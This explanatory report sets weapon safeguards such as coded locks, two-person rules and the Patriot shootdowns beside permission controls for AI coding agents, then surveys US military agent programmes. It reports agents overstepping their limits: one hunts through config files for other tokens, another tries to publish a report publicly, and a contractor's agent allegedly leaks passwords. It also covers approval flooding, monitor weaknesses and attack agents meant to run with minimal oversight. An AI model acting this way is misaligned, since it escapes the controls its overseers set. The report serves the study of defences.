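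Commanders worried most that all the locks might depend on one message, a weakness the figures leave out. If the headquarters that holds the codes is destroyed, or its radio link fails, every weapon waiting for a code becomes useless at once. Wiesner told Kennedy he was confident that the hardware would not make the weapons less reliable, but acknowledged that they would not work without the code and that getting it to them was a problem of communications and management. He argued that any place able to receive an order to fire could also receive a code. Officials already feared that an attack would destroy NATO's weapons in Europe before anyone could authorise their use.

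A government can reduce the danger by giving the codes to more people in more places, but Elliott points out that this raises the chance that someone reveals or misuses them. For a long time, the Navy left PALs off its submarine missiles. A submarine at sea is hard to capture and hard to reach by radio, so a lock that needed an outside code would have added little protection and could have blocked an authorized launch. The Navy relied instead on several keys and on procedures that involved most of the crew. It later added a coded control to the submarines.

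A nuclear deterrent barely meets the condition of tolerable refusal set out earlier. Refusing to fire is harmless on ordinary days, but if a government ever needed the weapon, a refusal could mean losing it, and an enemy who expected the refusal might be less afraid to attack.

### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

The best-known story about the always/never problem comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the missiles fitted with coded locks. Blair wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, set the code to eight zeros so that the locks would never delay a launch. *Launch Codes for Dummies*, on Military.com, carried the claim in June 2004 and added that "everyone" at the command knew the code.

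After the story spread again in late 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), citing *Foreign Policy*, reported that the military denied a code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the military also explained in its reply that crews must first enable a missile and then command its launch from two separate control centres, with codes that the centres do not store. This explanation describes the current system and gives little information about the period the reports described, 1962 to 1977.

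Blair stood by his story. According to IFLScience, he cited an unclassified Minuteman technical manual, which stated that the code switches "under normal conditions" would be set at 00000000. The edition he used took effect in June 1973, and a photograph in it shows eight thumbwheels, all at zero. The manual is evidence from the right period, but it does not settle whether eight zeros was the unlocking code. The switches may have been left at zero while locked, as the wheels of a combination padlock can be.

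Some details of the story fit the record poorly. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on such a link until a feasibility report was ready, so a working code from 1962 is hard to believe. Elliott, who repeats Blair's account, notes that an eight-digit code matches none of the usual PAL categories. That objection is weaker, because the missiles used a different system from the bombs, and details of that system are not public.

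Both sides may be partly right. The switches may have stood at zero because the coded lock was not yet in use. In that case, crews could enable missiles without a secret number, as Blair said, and the zeros were not a code that enabled anything, as the military said. This is a guess, but it would explain why the denial is so narrowly worded. Neither side is neutral, since Blair campaigned against the weapons and the Air Force had a reputation to protect.

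Blair's account of the pressure for speed is easier to accept. He told the National Park Service, which preserves a former Minuteman site, in an interview that a crew could receive an order, decode it, fetch the keys and codes from the safe and fire the missiles in 60 seconds. A force that trains for that speed will resent anything that adds seconds, and a lock works only if its owners are willing to keep the code secret.

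### Air defence has no comparable lock

A conventional air-defence battery has much weaker restraints. Weapons hold is mostly an order that the crew has to follow. Public manuals for the American Patriot missile system describe no equivalent of a PAL, and the crew has everything it needs to fire.

The crew does have some technical controls. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer recommends targets and an operator must give the command to engage. In automatic mode, the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. The "engage hold" order described earlier blocks fire at one chosen target in that mode. Crews can also keep the launchers in standby, so that no missile can leave until someone makes them ready. None of these controls depends on the targeting software's decisions, but people in the battery can change them at any moment without a code from higher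 command.

Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed one of them, a British Tornado returning to base, and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew checked for an electronic friend-or-foe reply and got none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

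The board found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery was also working largely on its own, without its full communications equipment, and so had a poor picture of the air traffic around it. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

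A strict weapons hold would not have saved the aircraft, because every control status allows self-defence and the crew believed they were under attack. The operators had the authority to refuse but no independent information to base a refusal on, so their decision added little to the computer's.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had displayed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a battery that had kept its launchers in standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When the false track appeared, an order came to bring the launchers to ready. Nobody ordered the crew to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

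In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous. If one sortie in 10,000 had looked like a missile, the crews would have faced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

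Launcher standby came closest to hard enforcement of all the controls in the two shootdowns, because no missile could launch while it was on. According to Scharre, it worked until someone took the launchers off standby. The order to make the launchers ready was meant as preparation, but because automatic mode was on, it had the same effect as an order to fire.

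## Which weapon safeguards have a working counterpart for software agents?

The coded lock, the fuze's check for signs of launch, the master arm switch and the two-person rule all have software counterparts, but none carries over completely. The four conditions for enforcement (coverage, recognisability, separation and tolerable refusal) help identify where each falls short.

### Coded locks and credentials

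A permissive action link (PAL) works because the people holding the weapon don't have the code. Docker's proxy separates an agent from its credentials in the same way, by keeping them outside the agent's virtual machine. Credentials improve on the PAL in some ways. An unlocked PAL leaves the weapon usable until somebody relocks it, whereas an online service can check a credential at every request, limit it to one operation and let it expire within minutes.

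The lock's position is harder to copy. A PAL blocks steps that every detonation needs, and a bomb crew that searched its base would normally find no spare code. A software credential usually controls only one of several ways into a system, and credentials for the others may be stored where an agent can find them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens.

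Access also spreads between agents. When one agent hands work to another, the permissions it passes on should shrink at each step, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Otherwise the second agent inherits the first one's permissions and its exposure to attack. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access. Separation is fairly easy for one credential, but this counterpart works only if the company also finds every other key and every agent that could grant or lend access.

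### Signs of launch and facts the agent cannot write

A fuze arms in response to forces that only a launch produces. The software equivalent is a rule that depends on the state of a system rather than the agent's account of it. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared group of computers and tried to delete it. A monitor could look up who started that job and block the deletion if it wasn't the user.

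The agent must not be able to change the information that the rule depends on. NIST, the U.S. government's standards institute, covers this in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under mandatory access control, a user or program that can access data still cannot change the data's security labels or the rules governing access.

Physics gives a fuze this protection, since nothing on a lorry spins a shell as a gun barrel does. Every computer record comes from a program, which the agent may be able to run or edit. A rule that allows a release only after the software passes its tests resembles a launch sensor, but an agent that can rewrite the tests can produce the evidence itself. Two records may also share an origin. If one program marks a build as approved whenever the tests pass, the approval and the test result count as one sign, just as velocity and acceleration do for a fuze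 designer.

Whether these two safeguards carry over to software agents depends on whether software can recognise the conditions they check. System state can show who owns a job, which database a command would change or whether a freeze is in force. It rarely shows whether anyone wanted the action, because a database looks the same before a wanted deletion as before an unwanted one. Designers of nuclear weapons face the same problem and address it with a separate signal of human intent.

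### Master arm switches and planning-only modes

A master arm switch and a planning-only mode each disable one class of action while other work continues. Both mainly prevent accidents, because the pilot or user can end the restriction at will. The better planning modes give the agent only read-only tools. This makes them stronger than the switch in one respect, because the agent cannot give itself other tools, whereas the pilot can operate the switch. A mode that only instructs the model has no equivalent of the switch.

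The aircraft switch is simpler because it disables the trigger whatever the pilot is aiming at. A planning mode that allows some commands must separate those that only read from those that change something. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a Python setup script, and with it any code the script contains. Read-only permissions avoid this problem.

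Ending the mode can also do more than the user intends. In 2003, the order to make the Patriot launchers ready became an order to fire because the system was in automatic mode. A user who approves a plan in Replit because it looks sensible likewise starts the work. This safeguard depends on separation, so someone other than the agent must control the switch, and turning it should take a deliberate act beyond approving a plan.

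### Who may be the second person?

The two-person rule already has a civilian version. In control AC-3(2), dual authorization, NIST tells organisations to require approval from "two authorized individuals" for the privileged commands or other actions they select, to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the danger of delay when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, which reflects the condition that refusal must be tolerable. Another control in the catalogue allows an override, with a record for auditors, when a life or a critical mission is at stake.

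These controls do not mention AI agents, but in August 2025 NIST proposed versions of its guidance for single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft meant to withstand the most capable governments, applies AC-3(2) to AI companies. It emphasises operations on a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and requires at least one approver of these operations to come from the most heavily vetted staff. Software enforces the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between people or by holding the operation until several people have approved it.

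An agent probably cannot count as one of the two individuals required by AC-3(2). Elsewhere in the same group of controls, NIST uses the term "subjects", defined as users or processes acting on their behalf, which would include an agent. AC-3(2) uses "individuals" instead. The control is also meant to protect against insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a form of insider threat, so it cannot let an agent approve its own request. An agent also usually acts with its user's authority, so the agent's request and the user's click represent one authorised party. By this standard, the usual approval gate in a coding agent is a one-person control.

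A model can still have a veto, as long as its approval never replaces a person's. Adding a poor model then causes delays, but it doesn't let extra actions through if people keep checking as carefully as before. They may check less carefully once they know a model has already screened the action.

Two approvals also need to come from two different sources. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case from a study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset gave both confirmations in the same conversation, and was not the owner.

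### What the approver must see

Launch officers confirm an order that reaches them from higher command, but a person approving an agent's action may see only a description that the agent wrote. Kodathala and colleagues tested how much this matters with 15 language models as approvers. In one example, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent's call would also have sent a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the call when they received the agent's description, which left out the copy, but all 15 refused when they received a summary that trusted software had produced from the call itself.

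The trusted summary raised the share of all attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment shows what information an approver needs but not how well a person would use it.

Kodathala and colleagues base their standard on European payment rules, which tie the code a payer enters to the amount and recipient the payer sees, so that nobody can use the approval for a different payment. For agents, an approval must be tied to the exact action that runs, and a compromised agent must be unable to produce that approval. In four of the eight agent frameworks where they could measure this, the action could change between approval and execution.

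In their own design, a gateway on a separate machine stores the call, displays it on the user's phone and, once the phone has signed it, runs only the stored version. The phone was not measurably better than a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer, although it would help if an attacker controlled that computer. Most of the benefit came from showing the user the true action and preventing later changes to it.

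Even an approver who sees the exact command may not know enough to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval request contributed to the problem. The requests show commands without their effects on the files. An approver needs to know which records will change, on which system, and whether anyone could restore them.

### How often do people approve without looking?

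Anthropic has published an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

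Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts. Testers with no project of their own at risk may also be less careful than people at work. The decline during sessions is therefore more informative than the overall rate, though boredom with a paid task may have made it steeper.

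Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. People who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than people who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, rather than because awareness makes people careless. The sample was not representative, and the answers are self-reported.

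*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people on the job through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The typical size of the agents' submissions did not change, so easier work probably doesn't explain the rise. Code review differs from answering permission prompts, but the pattern is similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

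These figures matter for any two-person rule. If each approver independently catches a dangerous command with probability h, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − h)²

If each approver catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, two together catch 25%. If each catches 5%, two catch just under 10%. A second inattentive person adds little, which is why the Air Force requires both people to understand the task.

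### Is a second model an independent check?

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate stayed level however long the session lasted. Anthropic's totals are also enough to calculate how the testers and the classifier would have performed together.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
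| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. In fact 110 did, probably because some commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

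Two models may make the same mistakes more often than a model and a person would. Models from one company are likely to share training data and methods, and rival companies train on much of the same public text. Neither Anthropic nor Kodathala and colleagues measured how much shared training contributes to shared mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. A company could likewise get its second model from a different developer.

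Using models from different developers doesn't help if both models receive the same misleading information. The 15 models that approved the email with the hidden copy came from nine companies. To limit the misleading information its classifier receives, Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls from the input, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls themselves. The agent then can't argue for its action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the removed text made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

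Both models still read the user's messages, and most of the classifier's mistakes came from interpreting them. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier, presumably like the agent, treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the request did not clearly authorise.

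### Limits on the number of requests

An agent that keeps making bad requests will eventually get one approved, even by a good reviewer. If the reviewer catches each bad request with probability h, the chance that at least one of n gets through is 1 − hⁿ. If h is 90%, that chance is 10% for one bad request and 65% for ten. An approval budget limits n by automatically refusing every request after a set number.

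Aljumaily and colleagues simulated budgets with a fully compromised agent and no monitor. They assumed a reviewer who catches at most 90% of bad requests, and a smaller share as requests accumulate.

| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

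The strictest budget prevented about four in every hundred ordinary tasks from being completed and still allowed a severe action in about one run in six. The exact figures depend on the assumed reviewer, but any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes would produce a similar pattern. When Aljumaily and colleagues put their strictest monitor in front of the reviewer, no severe action got through at any budget, because the monitor had already refused those calls. A budget is therefore a useful backup to fixed rules but a poor substitute for them.

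Budgets have drawbacks that the simulation leaves out. An agent might use its only request on something trivial and then be unable to get approval for a necessary step. If the count restarts with each session, opening new sessions bypasses the limit. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway therefore also caps the requests waiting for each user, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after repeated refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on floods within a run in any of the seven existing frameworks where they could measure it.

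### Where the comparison breaks down

Designers of a nuclear weapon can put a barrier around the parts needed for detonation because it has only a few known routes, whereas a networked computer has many routes to a given harm and gains more whenever someone adds a tool or connection. Parisel argues that permissions that look harmless separately can be harmful together, for example when one agent writes a file that another reads and acts on. His argument is theoretical, but a simple calculation shows why the number of routes matters. If a forbidden effect has 20 routes, and each has an independent 99% chance of being closed, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

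A warhead will not go looking for the open route, but an agent might. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents try other paths after a refusal by design. One interviewee refused several requests and then could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit. This persistence is often useful, as when an agent finds a way to finish without private data. But Anthropic also describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. (The classifier blocked the attempt.)

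Unlike an accident, an agent can search for a way past a safeguard. This difference matters most for fuzes and strong links, which are mainly meant to withstand accidents. PALs were always meant to stop people, who can also search for a way past, so the locks only delay them until guards can respond. For an agent, the closest equivalent is a rule that stops it and alerts a person after its requests have been refused repeatedly.

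Crews almost never receive permission to unlock a nuclear weapon for use, while a coding agent may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the number of actions to oversee also grows with the number of agents. At this volume, even a small error rate produces frequent errors. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls by Anthropic's own staff, or 40 in every 10,000. No company could assign two qualified people to every command, as is possible for every operation on a nuclear weapon.

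### Does it help to count only the consequential actions?

A fairly good answer to the objection about frequency is that weapon-style controls need to apply to only a few actions. AC-3(2) covers only the commands an organisation selects. Deleting a live database, erasing backups and lifting a freeze are rare, so a company could require two people for each without slowing routine work. People may also take such decisions more seriously, as Claude Code users seem to do with plans.

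It is less convincing on the other two differences, because somebody must decide in advance which actions are consequential. Any sensible list would include deleting a storage volume, as happened at PocketOS, and deleting a production environment, as happened in the Amazon outage. Such a list would not have protected the Railway customer whose database was overwritten, because the harmful step was an ordinary change to a connection setting. An agent that is refused a listed action may also reach the same result through unlisted ones.

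The list works better if it names an effect on a particular resource and the system holding that resource enforces the restriction. For example, if a hosting company will not erase a volume until two people approve, an agent cannot get around the rule by sending the request through another tool, script or agent. But the agent could still overwrite the volume's contents through the database, so the database needs its own restriction.

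Requiring two people's approval works against harms that must pass through one identifiable point, such as erasing a storage volume or launching a missile. It fails against harms that build up through ordinary permitted steps, such as false readings in routine reports, because no single step clearly needs that approval.

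## What can AI agents reach in military command networks, and which rules limit them?

A military command network is the set of linked systems a military uses to gather intelligence, plan operations and pass orders to its forces. Language-model agents now work on some of these systems, and the harm one could do depends largely on its level of access. An agent with read access can search reports, sensor data and databases. An agent that can recommend also gives a person its conclusions, such as a list of possible targets. An agent with write access can change the orders or settings that forces or weapons act on, such as a strike order or a launcher's settings.

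If an agent can add names to a shared target list and crews treat that list as approved, its recommendations are in effect orders.

Most of the public information is about the United States. Its Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, although only Congress can formally change the name.

### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to shorten the time between receiving intelligence and giving commanders options. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and produce options within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The named contractors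 are Palantir, a data-analysis company that builds much of the Pentagon's targeting software, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents.

The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. By this account, the agents read and recommend. But the statement rules out only autonomous selection and striking, so an agent could still fill in a strike order for a commander to approve. The department hasn't disclosed whether its agents can do this, which systems they can write to, or what credentials they hold.

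The department's earlier AI strategy, from January 2026, described Agent Network more broadly, as covering everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The two descriptions are compatible if agents help at each step and people still decide, but the January wording doesn't specify who does what.

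The department turned to agents that plan fairly recently. In March 2025 it hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, a project to generate courses of action and test them in simulated wars. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a short survey for a Pentagon information centre, Friar and Payne (2025) noted that the United States had historically avoided letting AI act on its own initiative, especially with lethal force.

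### From a detected target to a strike in Maven

Agent Network builds on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System, the department's main software for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the steps between detection and strike. It draws on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents.

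Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Human analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user then selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could attack it, comparing their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the effects on live sensor feeds.

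Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. The transfers were slow, but they also meant that no detection reached the next system until a person moved it. On a single platform, permissions inside the software have to keep the steps separate.

CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so no single person had to decide at that pace. But fewer people now see each target before a strike. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000.

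Maven added language models after image recognition. One Palantir tool, Maven Agent Studio, provides interactive assistants that can use an organisation's information and tools. Another, Maven Logic, lets users build language-model functions without writing code. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action, and then used the same interface to move parts of the plan forward.

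Human users can therefore order a strike through Maven's software. Public sources don't establish whether an agent built in Agent Studio can do the same, or whether the software reserves strike orders for human accounts. This is probably the most important missing fact about the American systems, because reserving strike orders for human accounts would be hard enforcement.

Maven is also the best-documented case of such software outside the United States, since NATO allies use it. One feature helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with partners. It includes a library of disclosure policies that runs on a language model, and it automatically sends releasable material to partner networks. Nobody can reliably take back intelligence once it has been sent. It is unclear from Palantir's description, as CSIS quotes it, whether a person approves each release.

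### GenAI.mil and the agents that staff build

GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the platform began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Its models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use them for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and can save customised versions of ChatGPT for repeated tasks such as travel forms.

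By May 2026, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. But in September an official with access to the platform told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could not build agents on it, connect it to an inbox, or use its models from other software through a programming interface.

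The two accounts may use "agent" differently. The department's total might include saved assistants that answer questions from a set of documents but can't act without tools. Access may also vary between users. Either way, the total is a poor guide to how many agents can change anything.

Some staff-built tools go further than saved prompts. A Pentagon task force works alongside units and builds tools on GenAI.mil, Maven and a separate data platform, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The task force's leader said in November 2026 that one agent, built in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

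Even read access has risks. At the same event, Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, gave the hypothetical example of an AI system with proper access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment data. If asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, it could infer a list of weaknesses that appeared in none of its sources. An agent that scans many systems at once is well placed to draw similar inferences.

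The number of agents worries some of the people who have to manage them. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quoted a defence intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but called tracking each one's performance a major challenge. In the reporter's paraphrase, the official said governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official is a single unnamed source with no direct role in Agent Network, but does work in security.

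An agent can also enter a military network outside any official programme. In October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code account to a live Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies (summarised in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*). The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months, and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the department's unclassified network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit, but did not say whether it denied the connection itself. There is no public evidence that the agent reached classified networks. If the report is accurate, the agent gained access even though the department had already banned Anthropic's products.

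### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for more sensitive material.

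The tools' stated purposes are to combine data, improve situational awareness and support decisions, which involve only reading data and making recommendations. But the department described the permitted use only as "lawful operational use", and Federal News Network found it unclear what the tools would do. Classified networks are also used for mission planning and weapons targeting.

Until then Maven's language tools had run on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers, including all of Maven's. A federal judge had ruled against the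 designation in August, but Michael said it still stood under a second law, pending another court's decision. The dispute shows that a supplier's terms are an uncertain limit on military agents, because the military can switch suppliers.

The department is also starting to use AI to manage classification, according to Lawrence (2026), *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Classification labels help determine who may read a document. If a model assigned them without review, one mistake could let people and other agents read documents they shouldn't.

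### Which systems can do what

The table sets out the public record for each system. ECHOTRIBBLE, in the last row, is a US Army programme to obtain agents for attacking enemy computer networks.

| System | Reading | Recommending | Writing to systems that task forces or fire weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Intelligence and operational systems | Options for commanders | The department rules out autonomous selection and strikes. **Unknown** whether agents can draft or send orders. |
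| Maven Smart System | At least 179 data sources in one command's version in 2024 | Ranked forces for a strike, proposed courses of action | Human users can order strikes. **Unknown** whether agents can. |
| GenAI.mil | Sensitive unclassified material | Drafts, summaries and answers | No known connection. |
| Commercial models on classified networks | Secret and more sensitive material | Support for decisions | **Unknown**, apart from what is known of Maven. |
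| ECHOTRIBBLE | Enemy networks | Not its main purpose | Agents would disable targets themselves. No working tool is known. |

ECHOTRIBBLE is the clearest plan for an attacking agent. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit developing the tool with the Army, says on its project page that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". The agents are also meant to report back as little as possible, according to Help Net Security's summary of The Intercept's reporting. An agent designed to communicate so little would be hard to recall, because an order to stop has to reach it first. The Army did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing unintended damage.

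### Directive 3000.09 and the law

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

According to Senator Ruben Gallego's summary in a letter to the department, the directive requires such weapons to work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to stop them, and resist enemy manipulation. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. The directive bans no type of weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense (2023) when the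 current text came out.

The directive may not cover agents in command networks, because it applies to weapon systems, and software that finds a target, ranks the aircraft and prepares the order doesn't obviously count as one. It also exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not cover ECHOTRIBBLE. Two papers describe a gap between the directive's text and current software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software of the kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing definitions, and criticizes the use of "agentic warfare" interchangeably with the directive's categories.

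The text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. One aim, as quoted by Senator Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that shorter testing or weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The update was still pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

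In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act doesn't prescribe a mechanism for this policy or extend it to conventional weapons. A Senate panel approved wider rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

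One binding rule affects write access, though to software rather than weapons. Since 8 September 2026, the department has required people to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat all AI-generated code as unverified. The rule may slow the adoption of tools that can find and patch security flaws without human oversight, which Michael told Defense One (2026) in May would become more standard.

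### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, cyber-security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* names defence as a sector where agents already support critical work. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

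Much of the detailed advice follows older principles of computer security. Systems should check an agent's permission at every request. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over one component of a customer-support agent and reaches billing and refunds because the agent keeps using stored permissions without rechecking them. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions.

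The guidance recommends that several agents approve actions of moderate consequence. High-stakes actions also need a person's approval. The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval. Since agents may make the same mistakes, most of the protection for serious actions has to come from the person. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer.

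This last recommendation suits the tasks the department describes, reading and making recommendations, because commanders can go back to their earlier, slower methods if an agent stops scanning. It would be much harder to apply to a weapon under attack.

### Targeting as a "low-risk" task

About seven weeks after the guidance appeared, the department announced agents that continuously scan intelligence systems to support targeting. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance, because choosing what to bomb is not a low-risk task and intelligence systems hold a lot of sensitive data. The National Security Agency, which helped write the guidance, is part of the department. The department broke no rule, because the guidance is only advice.

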